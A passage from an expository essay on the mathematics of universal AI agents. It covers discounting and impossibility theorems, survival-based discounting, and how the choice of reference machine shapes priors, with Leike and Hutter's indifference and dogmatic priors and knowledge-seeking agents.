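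- Raising the reward at one step, without lowering it at any other, makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
- The ranking is continuous, so that streams that are very close to each other get nearly the same place.

The conflict is easiest to see if two streams count as close when they agree for a long time at the start. Take a stream that pays 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. The second condition makes it as good as a stream that pays its single 1 at step 100 or step one million. The later the payment comes, the closer the stream is to one that never pays. By continuity, a single payment is then no better than none, which violates the first condition. Discounting avoids the contradiction by making the payment worth less the later it comes.

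In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that even without continuity, no formula can give every stream a numerical score that satisfies the first two conditions. The impossibility therefore remains however closeness is measured. One could object, for instance, that a payment in the distant future is still a payment, and measure closeness by the largest difference at any single step, which would make the example fail.

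Their argument needs only streams of zeros and ones. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For each real number *r* between 0 and 1, let stream *r* have a 1 at step *n* if the *n*th fraction is smaller than *r*, and a 0 otherwise. If *s* is larger than *r*, stream *s* has a 1 wherever stream *r* does and at infinitely many other steps. Change one 0 in stream *r* to a 1. Its score must rise, leaving a gap between the old score and the new one. The improved stream still scores below stream *s*, because we can move the extra 1 to a step where stream *s* has a 1 and stream *r* has a 0 without changing the score. The gaps for different real numbers therefore never overlap. But every gap on the number line contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so there can't be a separate gap for each real number.

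This also settles the version with the largest single difference. If we gradually raise a constant reward from the lowest level to the highest, continuity implies that at some point it is exactly as good as a given stream. That constant could serve as the stream's score, but Basu and Mitra proved that no such score exists.

An agent can still treat all times alike if it doesn't have to rank every pair of streams. One rule prefers the stream whose running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. In the two rooms, the totals are level at 10 bits after five steps and the ring room leads from then on, so the rule chooses the ring room without a discount. It can't rank two streams when the lead keeps changing, as it does between the stream with doubling runs of ones and zeros and its mirror image. It also doesn't stop an agent from postponing a growing reward, because waiting one more step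 always looks better. So an agent doesn't need a discount to choose between these two rooms, but the theorems rule out a general scoring formula without one.

### A chance of ending

The sum also becomes finite if the agent may stop working at any time. If it survives each step with probability γ, a reward *t* steps away arrives with probability γᵗ, and the expected undiscounted total is

Σ γᵗrₜ

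This is the geometric formula, but γ is now a property of the machine. Every reward that the agent lives to collect has the same weight. Chichilnisky and colleagues defend the same idea for society under the name "extinction discounting", which weights each future generation by its probability of existing. They need to assume that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and that each person's welfare is bounded above and below. For an agent, the first assumption corresponds to a finite expected lifetime. Four-step empowerment satisfies the second because it is limited by a finite set of actions.

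A physical rate of failure also solves the problem of step length. If a robot has a 10% chance of failing in any second, γ is 0.9 per second and about 0.949 per half-second, and nobody has to pick either number. In the two rooms, the agent would enter the branching room only if it had more than about a 26% chance of failing at each press. Any robot that usually lasts more than a few presses would choose the ring room, so a rough estimate of its reliability is enough.

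Real machines wear out, so their chance of failure changes with age, but this causes no inconsistency. The probability of surviving to a later date, given survival so far, is always proportional to the original probability, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. Uncertainty about the failure rate can cause a problem. Suppose higher rates seem exponentially less likely, with an average of κ per step. The probability of surviving *t* steps is then 1/(1 + κt), which falls so slowly that the expected lifetime is infinite. The ring room's expected total is also infinite, which violates the first of the two assumptions. An agent that is sure its failure rate exceeds some small minimum avoids this, but the minimum needs a justification.

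The calculation also assigns zero to everything after the failure. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this when they offer the justification, saying that the agent doesn't care what happens after its death. A chance of ending can therefore replace γ only if we also specify a value for having ended. At γ = 0.9, a value above 1.67 bits per step was enough to change the choice of door.

We can measure the death rate of an animal or the failure rate of a machine that runs until it breaks. But many programs end because a person switches them off. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on the quality of its outputs. If operators run an agent longer when they like what it does, its chance of survival depends on their preferences, and so does a discount derived from that chance.

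## What does the reference machine decide?

An agent exploring an unknown world has to start with some beliefs about it. A universal prior provides these beliefs based on program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes the beliefs, so it can change what the agent does before it has learned much.

### Program length as a measure of simplicity

Many explanations fit any finite set of observations. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

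The length K of the shortest program quantifies this preference. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. A world ν is simple if a short program can compute how it responds to an agent. Its prior weight is 2^(−K(ν)), the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight.

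Suppose we replace the reference machine U with another universal machine V. Since V is universal, it can run a translator that lets it execute programs written for U. If the translator is *c* bits long, then

K on V ≤ K on U + c

This is the invariance theorem. The same *c* works for every string, and a translator in the other direction gives the reverse bound. Legg and Hutter expect *c* to be small for reasonable machines, and conclude that complexity is almost independent of the choice of machine. But even a small increase in length can greatly reduce a world's weight, and an extra 100 bits divides it by about 10³⁰.

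### Why a predictor recovers from a bad start

Even a factor of 10³⁰ does limited harm to prediction. Suppose a predictor has to guess each symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones generated by some program. It gives every possible program a weight of 2^(−length) and guesses the symbol with more total weight. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong symbol are ruled out. The total starts at no more than 1, so after *n* errors at most 2^(−n) is left. The true program, whose length is K, always keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so *n* can't exceed K.

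On another machine, the limit rises to at most K + *c*. A predictor might therefore make 100 more errors, which hardly matters in a sequence of a million symbols. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) accept that prediction works on any universal machine in this sense, but show that no similar result holds for AIXI.

A predictor has two advantages over an agent. It sees the correct answer whatever it guesses, while an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. A predictor's errors also don't change the rest of the sequence, but an agent's error can prevent everything that would have come later.

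Legg and Hutter describe a game with neither advantage. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for a "Yes" and nothing for a "No". After 12 rounds, a sensible player has noticed the pattern and says "Yes" again, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" in the 13th round. They use the game to argue that an intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows. But what seems likely depends on the prior. If the reference machine has a very short program for this questioner, "No" becomes the sensible answer. A guarantee of at most 100 extra errors doesn't help the player here, because the first error is fatal.

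### Two doors and two switches

The choice of reference machine can determine what an agent does even in a harmless world. Suppose an agent stands before two doors, and entering one locks the other for good. Behind each door are a lamp and a switch, and the agent doesn't know whether "up" turns the lamp on or off. Flicking the switch once reveals the answer, so a knowledge seeker's expected gain, in bits, equals its uncertainty about the switch.

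On machine U, the two possible wirings of the left switch have equally short programs. Each has a probability of one half, and the left door offers 1 bit. For the right switch, the program for one wiring is four bits longer than the other. Its weight is 1/16 of the other's, so the probabilities are 16/17 and 1/17, and the right door offers

(16/17) log₂(17/16) + (1/17) log₂ 17 ≈ 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.32 bits

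With machine U, the agent enters the left room. Suppose we keep the world and the formula for information gain the same, but replace U with a machine V that differs only in swapping the names of the two switches before it runs a program. The information gain is then 1 bit for the right door and 0.32 bits for the left, so the agent enters the right room.

The invariance theorem holds here with a small constant, because a translator only has to swap two names. A predictor that watched somebody else flick both switches would soon predict both correctly, whichever reference machine it used. But the agent learns about only one switch, and the reference machine determines which one.

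| Difference in program length | Expected gain from the switch |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| 2 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 4 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 8 bits | 0.04 bits |

If the doors are otherwise equal, a one-bit difference is enough to decide between them, and a single character of ordinary program text usually takes eight bits.

The two-room example is only slightly more robust. The ring room offered about 4.6 bits when all 24 of its wirings were equally likely, compared with four bits in the branching room. Suppose one ring wiring, such as "button 1 leads to cell 1, button 2 to cell 2" and so on, has a program four bits shorter than each of the other 23. Its probability rises to 16/39, and the ring room offers only about 3.6 bits. If the wirings of the branching room remain equally likely, the agent now enters the branching room instead.

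Programmers face a similar choice. In Aslanides's maze, the possible worlds differ only in the position of the dispenser, so program length barely distinguishes them. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter therefore listed the tiles row by row from the agent's starting corner and treated earlier tiles as simpler. They tested an agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. In a maze without randomness, it got much more reward than an agent that gave every tile equal weight, because the dispenser happened to be on one of the "simple" tiles. If the list had started at the opposite corner, the agent would have gone to the far end of the maze first.

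### A prior that makes every action equal

Leike and Hutter study how badly the choice of reference machine can affect AIXI. They assume that rewards come from outside the agent and lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. Their first construction, the indifference prior, also requires a finite lifetime of *m* steps.

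Suppose the agent has two buttons. Leike and Hutter define a machine on which every program must begin with *m* additional bits, one for each step of the agent's lifetime. On each step, the machine swaps the two buttons if the bit for that step is 1 and leaves them alone if the bit is 0. The rest of the program runs as it would on an ordinary machine.

All strings of *m* bits have the same weight, so on every step the agent thinks it equally likely that the buttons are swapped or not. For any world in which the left button gives the reward, there is an equally probable world in which the right one does. The agent can't learn from experience which button to press, because the bits for past steps contain no information about the next step. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how its programmer breaks ties. The proof also works with more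 than two buttons if the additional symbols rotate them instead of swapping them.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. The trick also fails if the agent lives longer than the machine's designer planned. They point out, however, that prediction has a related weakness, because a predictor isn't guaranteed to make fewer than *m* errors in its first *m* guesses if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than *m* bits.

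### A prior that enforces any policy

The dogmatic prior is more troubling because it works for unlimited lifetimes and can make AIXI follow almost any policy someone chooses. It is possible because a universal prior only has to give every computable environment some positive weight. We can therefore shrink all the weights in any universal prior, give most of the freed weight to an environment of our choice, and still have a universal prior. Averaging over machines doesn't avoid this because, according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), an average that includes every universal machine leads to the same class of priors as choosing a single machine.

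Take any policy π that a program can compute, such as "always press the left button". Let ξ be the forecast of an ordinary universal prior, and build a second environment ν as follows:

- As long as the agent obeys π, ν gives each percept the same probability as ξ does.
- From the agent's first disobedient action onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.

Leike and Hutter call the second case "hell". They mix ν and ξ with weights of 1/2 and ε/2, where ε is small. After rescaling, the agent believes in ν with probability 1/(1 + ε) and in ξ with probability ε/(1 + ε). At ε = 0.01, these are about 99% and 1%.

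While the agent obeys, ν and ξ make identical predictions about everything it sees, so these probabilities never change. The agent could distinguish ν from ξ only by disobeying.

We can now compare the agent's options, using a scale on which 1 means the maximum reward at every step. If π is worth more than ε under ξ, obeying is worth more than ε under the mixture too. Disobeying is worth nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so its expected value is at most

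[1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

This is less than ε, so obeying is the only optimal choice. With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects 2% of the maximum reward from pressing the left button will keep pressing it, even if the right button would pay the maximum forever. It disobeys only if the reward it expects under π falls to about 1% of the maximum.

The machine that produces this prior is close to an ordinary one. Ordinary programs need only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run on it, which is seven bits for ε = 0.01. A predictor using the dogmatic machine would therefore make at most seven more errors, while AIXI may perform poorly for its whole lifetime. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the dogmatic prior as its main example of how AIXI can fail to approach optimal behaviour.

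Leike and Hutter apply the result to familiar tasks. When AIXI earns a point for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make it predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Given a row of slot machines, it can stay with any machine that pays something. But an agent that always looks just one step ahead does succeed at predicting sequences, because it doesn't look far enough ahead for a threat of hell to deter it. So the effect of the reference machine depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

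### An agent that never leaves the corner

Aslanides reproduced this behaviour in his maze. He gave a Bayesian agent a prior under which the tiles next to its starting corner were very probably traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step forever if it fell into a trap, and 1 point per step while it waited in the corner. The maze actually had no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and collected no positive reward.

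We can estimate how strong such a belief has to be. In his standard maze, the dispenser gives 100 points with probability 0.75, or 75 points per step on average. Suppose the agent expected to get that much immediately if the next tile was safe. If it believed the tile was a trap with probability *p*, moving would be worth 75(1 − p) − 5p points per step, which is less than −1 if *p* is above 95%. An agent that expected a long walk to the dispenser would stay put at a lower *p*.

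Aslanides used a small set of possible worlds, and his rewards weren't limited to the range from 0 to 1, so his demonstration doesn't directly test Leike and Hutter's theorem. It does reproduce the mechanism, since the agent could correct its belief only by taking a step that the belief made unattractive. He chose the prior to produce this result, so we can't tell from the experiment how often an ordinary prior would do the same.

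### Intelligence scores

These results also affect the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed. The score of a policy π is its expected reward in each environment, weighted by simplicity and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν), summed over all environments

AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. *From AGI to ASI* still treats the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, but describes AIXI's optimality as relative to the prior. AIXI doesn't do best in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, and this holds even when that prior makes AIXI obey a dogma.

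Leike and Hutter prove that the score can change almost completely with the machine. If we build AIXI on a dogmatic machine with a very bad policy as the dogma, but keep an ordinary machine for the measure, AIXI's score can come as close as we like to the lowest possible one.

We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. We look up AIXI's first action and define an environment that gives zero reward forever if an agent starts with that action, and maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. If the measure gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI and every agent that starts with the same action score at most 0.001, and all other agents score at least 0.999.

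Similarly, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on a suitably chosen reference machine. It is enough to make the policy a dogma, so that AIXI itself would imitate it on that machine.

Pareto optimality avoids the problem because it doesn't use weights, but it is useless for comparing policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal on every machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too. For any policy, if another policy departs from it, some computable environment rewards the first at that point and punishes the second. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", although they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

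Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, lists the reference machine as one of two problems with the score. The other is that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex. He proposes to let environments vote on which of two agents is more intelligent. With infinitely many voters, the result depends on an ultrafilter, a mathematical rule that determines which sets of environments count as a winning majority. Different ultrafilters can produce different winners, and nobody can write down a useful one explicitly. Alexander accepts this and calls the ultrafilter a catch-all for choices such as discounting and the acceptable level of risk. His proposal replaces the choice of a reference machine with the choice of an ultrafilter.

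### Do the bad priors work on a knowledge seeker?

Leike and Hutter prove their theorems for rewards that come from the environment. A knowledge seeker computes its own reward from its beliefs, so the theorems don't automatically apply to it.

The indifference prior does carry over. If the prior contains every version of each hypothesis that swapping buttons can produce, and gives these versions equal weight, then no button can be more informative than another, because whatever an agent might learn by pressing left in one version, it would learn by pressing right in the version with left and right swapped.

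Dogma is less effective on a knowledge seeker. For this agent, hell is a place with nothing to learn, but finding out whether such a place exists teaches it something. Suppose the left door leads to a single switch that provides 1 bit. The agent is 99% sure that the right room is empty, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it holds a library that would answer 50 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. Finding out which is true provides about 0.08 bits, and the chance of the library adds 1% of 50 bits, so the right door provides about 0.58 bits.

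If entering one room locks the other, the agent chooses the switch. If the library is real, the agent has given up 50 bits for one and will never find out. A bad prior can therefore badly mislead a knowledge seeker when the choice is final.

If both doors stay open, the agent visits the switch first. It then has nothing left to learn on the left, so it checks the right room, where it expects to gain 0.58 bits. The agent in Aslanides's corner never checked because it expected to lose reward by doing so. Expected information gain is never negative, so an agent that maximizes only information gain will test an uncertain belief once no other option offers more information.

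### What a knowledge seeker is guaranteed to learn

Orseau et al. prove that their information-seeking agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, whereas AIXI reliably learns to predict only the consequences of its own policy. The result holds for any countable set of hypotheses and any prior that gives the true environment positive weight. If the world is computable, a universal prior does this on every reference machine.

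Finite initial uncertainty limits the total information that the agent can expect to gain, which roughly explains the result. If some plan always had an expected gain of at least a tenth of a bit, the agent would keep choosing plans at least that good, and its total expected gain would eventually exceed the limit. The expected gain from the best available plan must therefore shrink towards zero.

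Expected gain is a weighted sum of the distances D(ν‖ξ) between each hypothesis and the agent's forecast. All terms are positive or zero, so for any plan

expected gain ≥ w(μ) D(μ‖ξ)

where μ is the true environment. Once even the best plan offers almost nothing, the right-hand side is almost zero for every plan. Except with probability zero, the weight w(μ) of the truth doesn't fade away, so the distance must. The agent's forecast then agrees with the truth about every plan, including the ones it rejects. This short argument doesn't cover the universal prior, whose initial uncertainty is infinite, but Orseau et al. treat that case as well.

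The theorem is good evidence for the rival view in worlds where every place stays accessible. Two knowledge seekers with different reference machines will explore in different orders, but both will eventually forecast correctly.

However, the theorem doesn't give a time by which the agent's forecasts become reliable. If describing the true world takes 100 more bits on one machine than on another, the agent may need 100 more bits of evidence before its forecasts are reliable. Aslanides's two model classes show how much the early stages can differ. After 200 steps, his information-seeking agent had explored 98.8% of the maze on average when it treated every tile as a separate unknown, but only 77.2% when its hypotheses differed only in the dispenser's position. This comparison varied the agent's initial beliefs, not the reference machine. Aslanides and colleagues describe intrinsic motivation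 as "highly model-dependent".

The guarantee also covers only the actions the agent can still take. Once it has entered the left room and learned how the switch there works, it correctly predicts the result of every action still open to it. It still doesn't know how the right switch works, but none of those actions depend on that switch. An agent with the other reference machine enters the right room and satisfies the theorem just as well. Avoiding inescapable traps doesn't help the agent here, because it can't leave either room once it enters, and it can only compare the two using its prior.

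Agents with external rewards face the same limits. Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the value of this policy approaches the best possible value, whatever machine sets the prior. But it measures that best value from wherever the agent has ended up. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can meet a similar standard by walking into a trap, since even the best policy earns little there. To show that the total loss from exploring grows more slowly than time, the thesis has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Thompson sampling also started slowly in Aslanides's maze, never finding the dispenser before step 50 in any of 50 runs. He attributes this partly to his planner, which looked only a few steps ahead.

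### Rewards that need no reference machine

Empowerment, path occupancy and state entropy need no reference machine if the agent already knows how its world works. The causal entropic force takes its probabilities from physics.

The machine can change the agent's choice when a universal prior has to supply the missing knowledge. Suppose an agent that maximises empowerment stands before the two doors with the lamps and switches, and looks one flick ahead. On machine U, it has no idea which way the left switch works. Both positions seem equally likely to turn the lamp on, so the left room has zero empowerment. It is 16/17 sure about the right switch, which therefore works like a channel with an error rate of 1/17. The capacity of that channel is

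1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits

The empowerment agent enters the right room, while the knowledge seeker with the same machine enters the left, because the empowerment agent avoids the uncertainty that the knowledge seeker looks for. Swapping the names of the switches reverses both choices. After one flick of a switch, the empowerment agent would know the wiring and have one bit of control in whichever room it had entered, but the other door would already be locked. If it had started with wiring diagrams for both rooms, each door would have scored one bit on every reference machine.

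## Can one universal machine be singled out?

In the example with two doors and two switches, a knowledge seeker entered the left room with reference machine U and the right room with V, although the machines differed only in that the names of the switches were swapped. An argument that singled out one machine would determine which room the agent enters in such cases, without anyone having to choose a door. We can test each proposed criterion by checking whether it prefers U or V, or leads to a third machine that treats both switches alike.

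### Machines that imitate one another

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts with an example of an unnatural universal machine. The example uses a string of zeros and ones that records a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no short program for this string, so it prints the string on random input with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints the string when its input is 0. When its input starts with a 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, but it prints the string on random input with a probability of at least one half.

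The second, unnatural machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the first, but the first needs the million bits to imitate the second. Müller hoped that unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general, so that a machine's weight could be the chance of reaching it by random imitation. He studied a random walk that starts at any universal machine and feeds it random bits. After reading some of them, the machine treats the remaining input as another machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. For example, the unnatural machine turns into the ordinary one when it reads a 1. The walk skips any bit that would lead to a machine that isn't universal.

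Suppose the walk spent a fixed share μ(U) of its time at each machine U in the long run, wherever it started. These shares would be a stationary distribution, and they would give every string *s* a probability that doesn't depend on a single machine:

P(s) = Σ μ(U) P_U(s), summed over all universal machines

Here P_U(s) is the probability that U prints *s* on random input.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. His proof uses a chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, which he compares to a computer virus. Machine Mᵢ reads *i* bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The probability that a walk starting at M₁ stays on the chain forever is

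(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.289

The walk therefore has more than a one-in-four chance of never returning to M₁. Since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, it eventually leaves each one for good, and each machine's long-run share is zero.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. Müller's example starts with a chosen universal machine and a reset word, such as 00, and includes only machines that switch to the chosen one whenever the word appears in their input. Random input keeps returning the walk to the chosen machine, which gets a weight of at least a quarter if the word has two bits. But the chosen machine could just as well be the one with the million random bits built in.

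In his second argument, Müller renames every string that the machines print, for instance by exchanging zeros and ones. If machine C imitates machine D after reading a certain bit, then the renamed C imitates the renamed D after the same bit, so a machine and its renamed version are equally likely in the walk. In the set of all universal machines, renaming can turn any string into infinitely many others, and all of them would need the same probability, which could only be zero. A smaller set of machines may avoid this problem, but then its renamed version works equally well.

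Müller illustrates renaming with a record of the exact condition of a box of gas. We can write the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and each format is a renaming of the other. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only the random walk, so this wider conclusion is less secure. But anyone who replies that one format is simpler needs a machine on which to measure simplicity. U and V are renamed versions of each other, so Müller's method can't choose between them.

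### Short translation programs

Another criterion is to choose a machine that seems ordinary and accept others only if short programs can translate between them and the chosen machine. Leike and Hutter calculated the lengths of such translators for the two bad priors they constructed.

| Machine | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on it | What a translator in the other direction must describe |
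|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime of one million steps | 1,000,000 | The ordinary machine and the lifetime |
| Dogmatic prior, threshold of 1/1024 | 10 | The ordinary machine, the dogma and the threshold |

The criterion rules out the indifference prior for an agent with a long life, because one translator is then very long. It doesn't rule out the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow a fixed policy because it expects zero reward forever if it deviates. Ordinary programs need only 10 extra bits on the dogmatic machine (the weights in the proof suggest 11). The translator in the other direction is also short if the dogma is simple, such as "always press the left button".

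A stricter limit would weaken the dogma. If ordinary programs could need at most five extra bits, the threshold of a prior built in this way would be at least 1/32. The dogma would then guarantee AIXI's obedience only while the expected reward from obeying was more than about 3% of the maximum.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the criterion only pushes the choice back to the machine we start from. If that machine were dogmatic, the criterion would accept other machines with the same dogma. The criterion also accepts both U and V, since a translator between them only has to swap two names.

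### Averaging over machines

If nothing favours U over V, we could use both. With U, one wiring of the right switch has a probability of 16/17, and each wiring of the left switch has a probability of 1/2. With V, the probabilities for the two switches are swapped. If each machine gets half the weight, the likelier wiring of each switch has a probability of 49/68, or about 72%. Each door then offers 0.85 bits, so the knowledge seeker has no reason to prefer either.

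The tie depends on the equal weights. If U gets 60% of the weight and V gets 40%, the left door offers 0.91 bits and the right door 0.79. Equal weights are easy to justify for two machines that are mirror images of each other, but infinitely many universal machines can't all have the same positive weight. Müller meant his stationary distribution to supply the weights. He proved that, for some restricted sets of machines, each string has the same probability under the random walk as under the weighted average, so averaging is a sound way to combine machines once someone has chosen the set.

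### Symmetric machines

Legg and Veness (2011) turned Legg and Hutter's intelligence score into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They wanted agents that act at random to score zero, so they used the first bit of every program to set whether the sign of the rewards is reversed.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, developed the theory behind this. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and give every environment a mirror image in which rewards become punishments and vice versa. A machine is symmetric if the shortest programs for an environment and its mirror image always have the same length. An agent that ignores its rewards acts the same way in both, so if it earns 0.3 in one, it loses 0.3 in the other. On a symmetric machine the two results have equal weight and cancel, so the agent's total score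 is zero.

This requirement is the right kind for choosing a canonical machine, because a measure of intelligence arguably shouldn't depend on the convention of writing rewards as positive numbers and punishments as negative ones. But it leaves infinitely many machines. Given a suitable way of encoding histories, Alexander and Hutter can make any universal machine symmetric, even the one with a million random bits built in, by adding one bit to its programs.

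A symmetric prior can be dogmatic too. One possible world behaves like an ordinary symmetric mixture of worlds while the agent obeys. After the first disobedient action, it gives −1 forever if the agent's past rewards add up to more than zero, and +1 forever if they add up to less. Reversing the sign of every reward turns this world into itself, so a symmetric prior can give it 99% of the weight. An agent whose past rewards add up to more than zero will then keep obeying to avoid the −1 rewards.

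A knowledge seeker has no external rewards to reverse, but it depends on the names of actions and observations. Alexander and Hutter leave it as an exercise to extend their method to these names. Suppose we add a bit to U's programs that determines whether to swap the names of the two switches. The new machine gives the same prior as the equal average of U and V, so each door offers 0.85 bits. If another bit determines whether to swap "up" and "down", the two wirings of each switch become equally likely and each door offers one bit.

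We still have to decide which symmetries to require, and requiring too many can prevent learning. Alexander and Hutter rename the actions once for the agent's whole history. If we instead use a separate bit to rename them at every step, we get the indifference prior, under which every policy looks equally good. One reason to stop at a single renaming is that a naming convention normally stays the same, whereas a world that swaps its buttons at random is a different world. This reason doesn't depend on what anyone wants the agent to do. Symmetry can therefore remove some arbitrary preferences, but it doesn't select a machine.

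Alexander and Hutter also suggest that the dependence on the machine may be useful. Someone who wanted to measure intelligence at chess could choose a machine on which environments involving chess have the shortest programs.

### Small machines, simple languages and physics

We could choose the smallest universal machine, but we would first have to decide how to measure size. In 1956, Claude Shannon showed that a universal machine needs only two symbols if it has enough internal states, or only two states if it has enough symbols. Renaming a machine's symbols also leaves its size unchanged, so there may be another machine of the same smallest size that gives short programs to different strings.

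Legg and Veness write that no canonical universal machine exists. They say that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp makes worlds built from lists more probable, one resembling Prolog makes worlds with logical rules more probable, and a very simple machine does the same for small mathematical and logical puzzles. They chose BF, a simple language that Urban Müller designed with only eight symbols.

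Their reasons were partly practical. Every sequence of BF symbols is a valid program, so they could generate environments by picking symbols at random. But they also had to modify the language:

- They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that not all environments would be predictable.
- They gave programs access to the agent's past actions.
- They discarded programs that exceeded 1,000 computing steps in any turn, and those that never read the input or never wrote any output.

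These decisions were reasonable for a test, but each one changes which environments are probable, and the simplicity of BF doesn't determine them.

A reference machine based on physics might be a more principled choice. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should closely resemble the structure of the real world, so that a problem's weight in the test reflects how often it occurs in reality. A simpler version could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics.

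Such a machine would suit an agent that has to act in our world, and accuracy is a better reason for choosing it than a preference for one of the doors. But Legg and Veness start from the wish that agents should deal well with real problems. For a knowledge seeker, the choice is also circular, because we would have to build in much of what the agent is supposed to discover. We also couldn't work out from the laws of physics how somebody wired the two switches. To assign probabilities to the wirings, we would need either statistics on how electricians wire switches or another rule for treating unknown cases.

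### Preferring weak hypotheses

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, wants to stop using program length. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he writes an agent's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the agent's program, f₂ is the machine that interprets it and f₃ is the world. The result depends on f₁ and f₂ together, so the program alone has no objective performance. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he compares the separation of software from hardware with Descartes's separation of mind from body. He proposes to treat the agent as part of the world, with the laws of nature as the only interpreter.

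To describe such an agent, he starts with the possible states of the world. A fact is a set of states in which something is true, and a vocabulary is a selection of facts. A statement combines facts from the vocabulary that can be true together, and it is simpler with fewer facts. A statement's weakness is the number of statements that contain it, including itself, so a weak statement leaves many possibilities open.

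Bennett (2024) proves in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that differences in simplicity come from the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has a word for every set of states, a single word can replace any longer statement, so all statements can be equally simple. This supports the relocation claim about program length, because whoever chooses the vocabulary decides what is simple.

Bennett therefore recommends the weakest policy that fits the examples seen so far, on the principle that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". He reports that in earlier experiments weak policies generalised 110% to 500% better than simple ones. He explains that simplicity often seems to work because a finite vocabulary that has developed under pressure to be efficient, as natural selection might ensure, will have short expressions for weak and versatile constraints.

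His proof of optimality assumes that all tasks are equally probable. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) applies this assumption to outputs that a learner hasn't yet seen. Suppose there are ten such outputs, and each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of correct outputs is equally likely. The chance that a policy still works is the share of these sets that contain only outputs it allows. A policy that allows eight of the outputs succeeds with probability 2⁸/2¹⁰, or 1/4. One that allows five succeeds with probability 1/32, so the first, weaker policy is better. But if the correct outputs always came from the five that the stronger policy allows, and the weaker policy excluded some of those five, the stronger policy would be safer.

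Bennett defends equal probabilities by saying that any others would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. This doesn't follow, because gravity has no preferences but still makes animals deal with falling objects more often than with rising ones. Counting tasks equally also depends on the vocabulary, and so does weakness. Suppose a lamp shines red or green when it is on, and the vocabulary contains only "on", "off", "red" and "green". We then add three words for why the lamp is off ("unplugged", "broken" and "switched off"), exactly one of which applies whenever it is off.

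| Statement | Weakness with four words | Weakness with seven words |
|---|---|---|
| On | 3 | 3 |
| Red | 2 | 2 |
| Off | 1 | 4 |

With four words, "on" is the weakest of these statements because we can leave it as it is or add "red" or "green". With seven words, "off" is weaker than "on", although the lamp and the facts about it are the same.

Bennett links the vocabulary to the physical system in which the agent exists, such as a particular computer. This helps when the machine already exists, but somebody still has to choose which machine to build, as with the attempt to derive a state description from a robot's body. Using the full vocabulary avoids that choice, but weakness then depends only on how many states a statement is true in, which requires a correct way to divide the world into states. Bennett's method therefore removes program length but still needs a privileged description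 of the world.

In the two-switch example, a vocabulary that described both switches the same way would make all their wirings equally weak. If we gave equally weak hypotheses equal probability, each door would yield one bit. The method would remove the biases of U and V, but only because someone had chosen a symmetric vocabulary.

### Philosophers on the universal prior

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has argued that universal priors don't justify a preference for simple explanations. On his view, their defining feature is the assumption that the world is computable, and their apparent preference for simplicity expresses that assumption. If he is right, showing that one machine measures simplicity correctly wouldn't by itself be a reason to trust its predictions.

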